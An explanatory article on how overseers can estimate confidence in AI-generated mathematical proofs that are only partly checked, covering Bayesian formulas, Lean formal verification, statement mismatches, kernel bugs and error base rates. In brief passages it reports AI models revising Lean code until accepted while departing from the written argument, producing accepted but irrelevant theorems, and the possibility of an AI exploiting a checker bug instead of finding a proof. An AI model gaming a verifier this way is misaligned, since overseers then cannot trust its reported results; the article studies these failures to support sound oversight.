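# How to set confidence in an AI's claim when only part of it has been checked

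## What partial verification is and how it changes a probability

Partial verification means checking only some of the steps or cases behind a claim. Overseers, the people or bodies that must decide how far to rely on an AI system's claims, now deal with it regularly because AI systems produce long arguments much faster than anyone can read them. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where people can usually settle in the end whether a proof contains an error.

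On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. The company warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some might contain errors, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

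About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more of this code as it obtained it. All ten results that the company had published earlier, on 1 August, had a formal proof that a machine can re-check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Readers of the October collection had hundreds of claims to judge, some with a complete machine-checked proof and many with only the manuscript.

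A claim is partially verified when someone has checked some, but not all, of the steps or cases in its supporting argument. A step is one inference, which can be right or wrong given what comes before it. A case is one instance of a general claim, such as a single number for which someone tests a conjecture. Some of the October results are partially verified because, as Xena points out, their Lean code proves only intermediate results.

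### Kinds of check

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. Its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects the proof, never accepts a step just because it looks plausible. But the kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, the version of the theorem written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem in words. Leech and colleagues noted that, four days after the release, no one had confirmed that the two matched.

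A human reader checks the argument in words, which is slow and, for research mathematics, requires a specialist. When OpenAI posted its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Some mathematicians think nothing replaces this kind of check. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he will not know OpenAI's results to be true until he has studied them himself. That is a reasonable standard for knowledge for a mathematician, but an overseer who has to act before the studying is finished needs a weaker standard, a defensible degree of confidence.

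Another AI model can also do the reading, or help with it. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked the AI model Astra what one central component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

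You can also test a general claim on individual cases. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's last theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and that one case refutes the statement. When a claim covers infinitely many numbers, it could still fail on an untested case, however many cases have passed.

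### True claims and sound arguments

A sound argument is one with no wrong step. A claim can be true even if the argument given for it is unsound. An overseer should distinguish between the truth of the claim and the soundness of the argument, because most checks test the argument.

OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that an error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The arguments were therefore unsound, but the theorems may still be true, and someone may yet prove them another way. Fourteen other manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics. An argument with even one bad step is unsound until that step is repaired, even if the repair is easy.

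An argument also depends on the results it cites. One example is the 62-page October proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If either of those had been wrong, the argument would have been unsound even if a reader had approved everything else in the 62 pages.

How much the difference matters depends on what people believed beforehand. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but she never did, so she would have had little reason to change her mind about it if the proof had failed. One of the October results answered a question that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, about building quantum operations with the help of a classical oracle. The answer was the opposite of what most people in the field expected, and if that proof had failed,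 most of them would have gone back to their earlier view.

In numbers, let t be the chance that the claim is true even though this particular argument for it fails. Then

P(true) = P(sound) + (1 − P(sound)) × t

Suppose an overseer puts the chance that an argument is sound at 0.8, and let t be the chance that the claim is true if the argument is unsound. The claim's probability is then 0.99 if t = 0.95 and 0.84 if t = 0.2. The two inputs are not independent, because a false claim can't have a sound argument. Someone who finds a claim surprising should therefore also start with a lower probability that the argument is sound.

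### Probabilities for statements that are already true or false

When an overseer gives a mathematical statement a probability of 0.8, the probability describes the overseer's information, because the statement is already either true or false. Suppose someone picks a 300-digit number at random. The chance that it is prime is about 1 in 690, based on the known density of primes of that size. Learning that its last digit is 7 raises the chance to about 1 in 276, because that rules out divisibility by 2 and by 5. A computer could quickly settle whether the number is prime. This kind of uncertainty, about what follows from known premises, is called logical uncertainty, and more computation could remove it.

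Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, though seldom with numbers. Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, note that many mathematicians firmly believed Fermat's last theorem before it was proved. They also quote the number theorist Alfred van der Poorten on the claim that there are infinitely many regular primes (a class of primes with a role in the theorem's history). He wrote that no one could prove the claim, but that "we 'know' from experiment", meaning extensive computation, and from heuristics that it is true.

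An overseer can reasonably give a provable theorem a probability of 0.8, even though standard probability theory assigns 1 to everything that follows from the premises. The theory assumes an ideal reasoner who has already done all the computation, which an overseer has not. In practice, a figure such as 0.8 refers to a frequency. Horvitz and Klein set the starting probability for their automated theorem prover from its record on earlier queries, sorted by properties such as source, size and structure. An overseer can similarly use the fraction of past arguments that turned out to be sound, counting those from the same source on problems of similar difficulty.

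### What a clean check is worth

A check that finds nothing wrong is more convincing when an error would have been easy to find. Proofs and Prompts discusses the book *Mathematica* by David Bessis, who asks the reader to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three different points. The reader tries, fails, and becomes convinced that two is the maximum. The failure is convincing because a third crossing would have been easy to find in such a simple figure. The same failed attempt on an eight-dimensional shape would be very weak evidence.

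Two quantities capture this. The starting probability, p, is the probability before the checks that the argument is sound. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the checks made would have exposed a flaw if there was one. Suppose for now that the checks never reject a sound argument. Then there are two ways to get a clean result:

- The argument is sound, with probability p, and the checks find nothing because there is nothing to find.
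- The argument is unsound, with probability 1 − p, and the checks miss the flaw, with probability 1 − d.

The chance that the argument is sound, given a clean result, is the first of these as a share of both together:

**P(sound) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))**

This is Bayes' rule applied to a check that found no errors. With p = 0.7, 700 of 1,000 arguments are sound and 300 are not. If d = 0.5, the checks expose 150 of the unsound ones. That leaves 850 arguments with a clean result, and the probability that one of them is sound is 700/850, or 0.82. If d = 0.9, only 30 unsound arguments pass, and the probability is 700/730, or 0.96. If d = 0, every argument passes and the probability stays at 0.7, however long the checking took.

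The probability after a clean check still depends on the starting probability, p. If p is 0.3, a clean check with d = 0.9 raises the probability to 0.81, which is less than the better argument, with p = 0.7, reaches after a clean check with d = 0.5. High confidence also requires a high d. An overseer needs a d of nearly 0.98 to get from 0.7 to 0.99.

Horvitz and Klein use the same formula for a proof search that is still running. Their program tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by looking for a counterexample, which is a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. It searches a very large set of candidate paths and closes each one when it finds a contradiction. The conclusion follows if every path closes and does not follow if any path stays open. As the search continues without finding an open path, the formula raises the probability that the conclusion follows.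 Here 1 − d is the chance that a search of this extent would find no open path even though the conclusion does not follow. They estimated that chance by running the program on many randomly generated problems.

Their setting also shows why the number of checks passed matters only through d. A problem with 20 clauses of three terms each has 3²⁰ paths, about 3.5 billion. Suppose a false conclusion would leave exactly one path open, equally likely to be anywhere. A search through half the space then closes about 1.7 billion paths without a failure, but d is only 0.5, so an overseer's confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.82. If a false conclusion would leave two paths open, the same search gives a d of about 0.75 and raises confidence from 0.7 to 0.90.

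The same is true of arguments in words. Suppose that any flaw in a 200-step proof has an 80 percent chance of being in one difficult step and a 20 percent chance of being in the other 199, spread evenly. Someone who checks 150 of the routine steps without missing an error has a d of 0.15, and their confidence in the proof rises from 0.7 to 0.73. If they instead check only the difficult step, just as carefully, it rises to 0.92. A second reader helps only by catching flaws the first one missed. If each reader independently catches half of all flaws, the second raises d from 0.5 to 0.75, but if both miss exactly the same flaws, d stays at 0.5.

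### Checks that reject sound arguments

Human readers and AI models also see flaws in sound arguments. Moshkovitz at first thought much of the Unique Games paper was unclear and made no sense, even though its result had a Lean certificate. A reader who stopped there could easily have marked a sound proof as flawed.

Let f be the false alarm rate, here the share of sound arguments that the check wrongly marks as flawed. A sound argument now passes with probability 1 − f instead of 1, and the formula becomes

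P(sound) = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Horvitz and Klein start from this more general form and simplify it, because their program can never find a counterexample to a valid conclusion. With p = 0.7, d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a clean result gives a probability of 0.95, only slightly below the 0.96 without false alarms.

The larger effect is on rejections. When f is zero, every rejected argument is unsound. In the thousand arguments above, a check with f = 0.2 and d = 0.9 rejects 140 sound arguments and 270 unsound ones. A rejected argument therefore still has a 34 percent chance of being sound and deserves a second look. If f equals d, the check rejects sound and unsound arguments at the same rate, so neither a pass nor a rejection changes the probability that an argument is sound.

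### Calibration

All of this takes numbers that somebody has to supply, and the test of whether they are any good is calibration. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies: of the claims given 80 percent, about 80 percent prove right. To find out, an overseer writes the forecasts down, waits until the claims are settled one way or the other, and counts. Here is an invented record for 210 claims:

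| Forecast | Claims | Proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |

This overseer is well calibrated at 60 and 80 percent but overconfident at 95. In the last row, twelve claims failed when only three were expected to, which is too many to be chance. The overseer may have set d too high, for example by counting the steps read instead of estimating how many errors the reading would have caught.

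If 70 percent of a model's arguments are sound, an overseer who answers "70 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell a good argument from a bad one. Checking the arguments helps to separate them. With d = 0.5 and no false alarms, the check splits the same thousand arguments into 850 that each have a 0.82 probability of being sound and 150 that have a probability of zero. The average probability is still 0.7, but the overseer now knows which 150 arguments to discard.

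## Establishing exactly what has been checked

An overseer can't estimate d without first stating which claim the check was about and which parts of the argument it covered. The first task is therefore to write a scope record that lists the claim, the exact files and versions examined, how they were examined, who or what examined them, and what was left out. The label "verified in Lean" omits most of this information.

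### The formal statement, the paper and the announcement

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that people call "the theorem": the formal statement, the theorem in the manuscript, and the broader achievement that the announcement attributes to it. A Lean certificate does not settle whether these three match. Someone has to understand the mathematical meaning of the formal statement and the manuscript to compare them, and has to judge scope, earlier literature and credit to compare the manuscript with the announcement.

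A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much the three can differ. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced with the AI model Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the ordinary Riemann hypothesis in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) adds that the main file contains four more theorems, about a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, and that "generalized" is accurate only in that limited sense.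 A scope record for this release would list five formal theorems, one of them certified by the joint statement, and no manuscript.

Outside confirmation may also cover only part of a claim. One of OpenAI's August results gives an infinite family of counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a statement about when an algebraic object determines the group it came from. A separate paper by Zhou gives a single counterexample, a pair of groups. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Zhou's pair is enough to show that the conjecture is false, so that conclusion would hold even if OpenAI's argument were flawed, but the claim of an infinite family would not.

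### Four questions about a Lean proof

In the November 2026 Xena post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has verified a theorem, particularly when an AI wrote the code.

**Does the formal statement match the statement in words?** Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's last theorem compiles as a statement, but no proof of it would compile, because it allows zero and is therefore false. Mistakes that make a statement false tend to come to light this way. A mistake that only weakens the statement is more dangerous, because the proof still goes through. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If an AI system writes "at least 1" instead, Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers any pair with a number below 1. The paper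 recommends a "claim card" that lists the variables, assumptions and conclusion in words, so that readers have a fixed description to compare the code with.

Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. In paper 194, for example, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension. The headline theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. An overseer should record the corollary as formally proved and the conjecture as depending on the proof in the manuscript.

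Even finding out what a formal statement means can take a lot of work. Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, lacks many of the definitions that modern research uses, so authors have to supply their own. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of such definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that a system from the company Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition makes the classification false, but weaker evidence that none makes it too easy to prove.

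**Does the code compile?** The record should name who compiled the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported compiling it, and all obtained the same exported proof file.

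**Does the code prove that statement?** A repository can display the right statement but prove something else under the same name, for instance after changing a definition so that the result becomes trivial. To rule this out for the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared the statement in that file with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match.

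To check whether the proof was valid or exploited a bug in the kernel, the communities ran the exported file through several proof checkers written by different programmers in different programming languages.

Few results have had this much attention. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the October papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. Until someone runs the tests, the overseer should leave those entries blank rather than fill them in from the good results elsewhere.

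### How often formal statements are wrong

The best measurement so far comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), in which experts spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had AI models audit each file three times. For 32 papers, the audit found nothing mathematically significant. For 11, it found mistakes in the Lean statement that the human review had missed. For the other 7, the error was in the published theorem, which lacked an assumption and was false as written.

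Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a probability by an expression containing the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A specialist would assume that condition without noticing, but a Lean statement has to include it.

Eleven in 50 is 22 percent, but with a sample this small the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 35 percent. The rate for AI-written statements may be higher or lower. These authors were careful and know Lean well, and 36 of their 50 papers were in the easiest of five difficulty classes. They also fixed every mistake before release, and nobody has found another since. The figure is best read as the error rate after expert review but before an AI audit, which is a good reason to do both.

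A second figure comes from Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind repository made up mostly of open problems written in Lean. By 2 October 2026, it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes to wrong ones. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. Most of these statements have no proof, so the maintainers don't get the warning that comes when a supposed theorem turns out to be unprovable.

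AI models can help with the comparison, but they make different errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test called LeanTrail, in which 17.9 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts that a result had been formalized were wrong because the Lean statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it identified only 52.4 percent of the results that did have a proper formal version. A yes from GPT-6 Sol is therefore much stronger evidence that a result has been formalized than a yes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a no from GPT-6 Sol is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

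The same authors audited a collaborative project that seeks faster ways to multiply large integers. Its website marked 88 percent of the project's 289 distinct entries as proved. It also marked five of the ten whole goals as proved, but only three of those proofs covered the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In one further session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted but got no closer to proving the open problem it was supposed to be working on. A scope record should therefore include a count of accepted theorems only alongside the one theorem that matters.

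### Placeholders, axioms and the 2026 kernel bug

Lean code can compile without containing a complete proof. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide to checking a Lean project, anyone can skip a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add a new axiom, including a false one. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For ordinary mathematics, it should list three standard axioms. A skipped proof appears as an extra axiom.

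Searching for the word "sorry" is not a good substitute for that command. Files that exist only to state a theorem for comparison often contain a deliberate "sorry" as a placeholder, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and this does not affect the real proof elsewhere. The search would also miss an added axiom.

In July 2026 a proof passed these tests but was wrong. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with AI assistance, it contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel dropped some parameters of one complicated kind of data type before checking them. A badly formed expression in those parameters could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On 28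 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against keeping separate checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But nanoda failed because of a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean, and Kumar's repository had been checked with an out-of-date version. De Moura also reports that a later AI-assisted search found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its programmers had copied that part of Lean's design. A second checker, like a second reader, increases d only if it can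 catch errors that the first misses.

Lean's developers have since made this kind of cross-checking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes an October release with four additional kernels and a single command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of the kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself but doesn't cover the software that turns it into a running program, so the developers translated con-leche into a second programming language and ship both versions.

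The remaining worry is that an AI system might look for a kernel bug when it can't find a proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent do this unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). For a proof that several current checkers accept, a kernel bug is a much smaller risk than a wrong statement. The record should still give the Lean version and the checkers, because an overseer who learns of a new bug needs to know which old proofs to run again.

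### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

When an AI system writes a proof in words and translates it into Lean, the proof in words can be wrong even if Lean accepts the translation, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write in Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT-6 found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

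This happens because the AI model in such systems revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop tests whether the reasoning still follows the original. If the original has an error, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from the original.

The main example Bastounis and colleagues give is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In Lemma 8.6 of the written proof, controlling the first m derivatives of one function takes m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result takes m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the pressure by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

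That concession settles what an overseer should conclude. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel has accepted a complete proof of it, the theorem is proved, even if the proof in words is a different one. The soundness of the written argument is a separate entry in the record. Once an overseer knows that a claim is true, the probability that the written argument is sound becomes

P(sound | true) = P(sound) / P(true)

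This assumes that the Lean proof is evidence for the written argument only because it shows that the claim is true. If the argument has a 0.8 chance of being sound and the claim was very likely true anyway (t = 0.95), a Lean proof raises that chance only to 0.81. If the claim was surprising (t = 0.2), the proof raises the chance to 0.95, because true claims of that sort seldom come with broken arguments. Someone who only needs the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has to check the paper.

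Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their argument covers every possible text, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't give an error rate for ordinary papers. A specialist can still compare one theorem with one formal statement.

### Proof as a social process

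Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton reject the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible when mathematicians read, criticize and use it, and that formal verification bypasses that process. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to the October release under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton ask who checks the definitions in a specification. By Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. Euler never excluded solids shaped like a picture frame, for which the answer is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that did. This is a strong point, and the mistakes in the *Annals* statements support it. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting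 theorems. Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's last theorem in September, and it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

The regress argument is that every checker runs on other software that somebody must trust: a compiler, an operating system, and so on down. Proponents cite the Collatz episode and blame nanoda's failure on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. De Moura's account of two unrelated bugs contradicts this explanation for nanoda, although the criticism would be fair for lean4lean. The regress shows that confidence in a checked proof can never reach 1, but not that it should be low, and running several different checkers raises it.

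In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defends Lean's underlying logic, type theory, a foundation for mathematics that blocks certain paradoxes by treating them as errors of grammar. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that the usual set theory can be translated into a system of this kind, and that a version of that system can be translated back, with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic. This defence covers the rules but not the program that applies them, which is where the July bug was.

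DeMillo and Lipton say that people learn nothing from an unreadable proof except whether it was verified. This is a strong complaint about mathematics as a discipline, but an overseer deciding whether to act on a theorem may need exactly that information. The complaint matters more when a claim has no faithful formal proof, because confidence then depends on people having read the reasoning behind it.

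### Recording a human review

A favorable review can mean anything from a line-by-line reconstruction to a quick look at the strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on OpenAI's ten August results and sorted what reviewers can find into four outcomes:

- A confirmed error is a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated assumption or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for someone else to verify it.
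- An expository omission is a missing or compressed derivation that a reader can restore without changing the claim.
- Verification incomplete means that the checking did not go deep enough to support a judgment either way.

Only a confirmed error makes the argument unsound as it stands. An expository omission counts as a pass once somebody has filled it in. The overseer should treat a step with an unresolved gap or incomplete verification as unchecked, so it adds nothing to d. Favorable summaries tend to leave out incomplete verification. For example, one reviewer of the first August result independently recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but said that he or she had not rederived every estimate, and the record should include both facts.

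After one objection was withdrawn, the Sienickis found no remaining confirmed error in any main result. They were assessing their own review project, which is a reason for caution about their overall verdict and, to a lesser extent, their categories. They also warn that 18 reports should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers.

### A scope record for one paper

The eighth of the August results concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Under the conjecture, a convex body in n-dimensional space has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its center of mass is at the origin and its interior contains no other point with whole-number coordinates. An overseer could use the Sienickis' audit to fill in the record as follows.

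| Entry | Ehrhart's volume conjecture |
|---|---|
| Claim | The upper bound on volume, in every dimension |
| Manuscript | Chapter 8 of OpenAI's collection, version of 1 August 2026 |
| Formal proof | Public repository at commit 94bc0fe, 2 August 2026, for Lean 4.32.0 |
| Author of the Lean code | The OpenAI model that produced the argument |
| Placeholders | None in the main result, according to the repository's metadata |
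| Human review | Two reports and no confirmed error; one recommends minor revision, the other major revision |
| Steps in doubt | Several compressed passages of analysis, including limits and the conditions for a positivity argument |
| Status of the written argument | Verification incomplete |
| Related work | A preprint by Liu on which bodies reach the bound, which does not verify the bound itself |
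| To run and record before relying on it | Comparison of the formal statement with the manuscript; list of axioms; recheck with several current kernels |

The two reviewers' recommendations should stay separate, because an average of "minor" and "major" would hide that one of them could not follow certain steps. The comparison in the last row is the most valuable check still to make. If the formal statement matches the bound in the manuscript and the recheck succeeds, the bound is proved, and the reviewers' disagreement matters only to people who want to use the written argument.

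## Setting the starting probability from known error rates

When the scope record shows that a claim depends on an argument nobody has fully checked, the overseer needs a starting probability, p, for that argument. The best source for p is the track record of a comparison group of similar arguments that people have already settled.

Reviewers already reason from known error rates. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes sending a number theory journal a long paper that claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer doubted the proof without looking for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this statement almost always hide a subtle mistake and that this one was very unlikely to be the exception. Fukui then spent months writing the argument in Lean and found that the manuscript never proved one condition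 on which everything else depended.

That reviewer had an excellent comparison group, because many people had tried the same problem and failed. An overseer judging an AI system's proof usually has several comparison groups, each similar to the case in some respects, and their error rates differ greatly.

### Errors in papers by mathematicians

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for mistakes in manuscripts on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before journals review them. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. MathArena then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, a member of the team, summarizes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

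| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The middle column alone gives three values of p. The chance that a paper has no flaws is 0.94 if only major errors count, 0.64 if minor errors count too, and 0.36 if edge cases also count. An overseer therefore has to decide which flaws matter, then pick p and estimate d for that same kind of flaw. Combining a p of 0.94 for major errors with a d measured on typos and missing assumptions would give a meaningless answer.

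Even the strictest of these figures leaves out some unsound arguments. A counterexample exists only when a theorem is false, so a search for counterexamples can't find a flawed proof of a true theorem. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) gives an example from his own work. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol told him that the proof of Theorem 17 in a paper he published in 2023 described some maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake months earlier.

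Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all of them were real. This is useful evidence about false alarms but a poor base rate, because he chose the papers himself and already doubted the calculation in his own paper. He also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

The fall in major errors, from 39 papers in 656 to 2 in 137, is probably real. If the rate had stayed at 6 percent, the later sample would have contained about eight such papers, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been roughly 1 percent. The size of the fall is much less certain, since two cases in 137 are compatible with an underlying rate from 0.4 to 5 percent.

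Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. But over a quarter of arXiv papers were acknowledging AI use by then, and he adds that a model may have a harder time finding errors in an argument that AI helped to write. These explanations have very different consequences for an overseer. The rate that a study reports is the share of papers with errors multiplied by the chance of catching them, or (1 − p) × d. Suppose that 10 percent of the earlier papers had a major error and the model caught 60 percent of those, which gives the reported 6 percent. Two changes could then have produced the later figure of 1.5 percent:

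- Authors fixed most errors before posting. The share of papers with a major error fell to 2.5 percent, and d stayed at 0.6. A paper that passes the check then has a 0.99 chance of having no major error.
- The errors became harder to find. The share stayed at 10 percent, and d fell to 0.15. A paper that passes the check then has only a 0.91 chance.

The overseer can't use the study's figures to tell these apart. But for a single paper, the overseer can ask the authors whether they ran an AI check before posting it and which model they used.

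### Errors that survived for years

An overseer also cannot estimate p from the number of corrections that journals publish. Fukui cites Grcar's finding that mathematics has a very low rate of published corrections, even though its papers are not notably freer of error than those in other fields. Melvyn Nathanson, writing in the *Notices of the AMS*, went further and guessed that more than half of the articles in such journals never get a genuine review.

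A well-known case of a long-lived error is Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions share a color. Kempe published it in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's recoloring method failed. The theorem itself was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check the cases.

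Vladimir Voevodsky, one of the most respected mathematicians of his generation, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. A well-known paper he wrote in 1989 also made a false claim. Fukui's explanation is that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. A good reputation may justify a higher starting p, but it also tends to lower d, because readers check less carefully.

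Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but it was missing one part, the quasithin case, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved it in 2004 in more than 1,200 pages. The original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it.

By contrast, experts were reading every line of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem because the result was so important. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. Time without an objection is a check like any other, and its d depends on how closely people were reading.

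### First Proof

The most careful measurements for AI systems come from First Proof, a nonprofit that tests them on problems mathematicians have solved but not published. The organizers run the tests themselves, and each system gets 24 hours without human help.

For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried candidate problems on several AI models and dropped two because the answer followed quickly from published results. None of the models they tried at that stage solved any of the ten problems they kept. Four systems then produced 39 solutions. Thirty experts graded these without knowing which system had written which, with two or three referees for each solution. They used four grades:

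- essentially flawless
- requires minor revisions, meaning a few errors that someone can readily correct
- requires major revisions, meaning a flaw that takes significant work to address
- should be rejected

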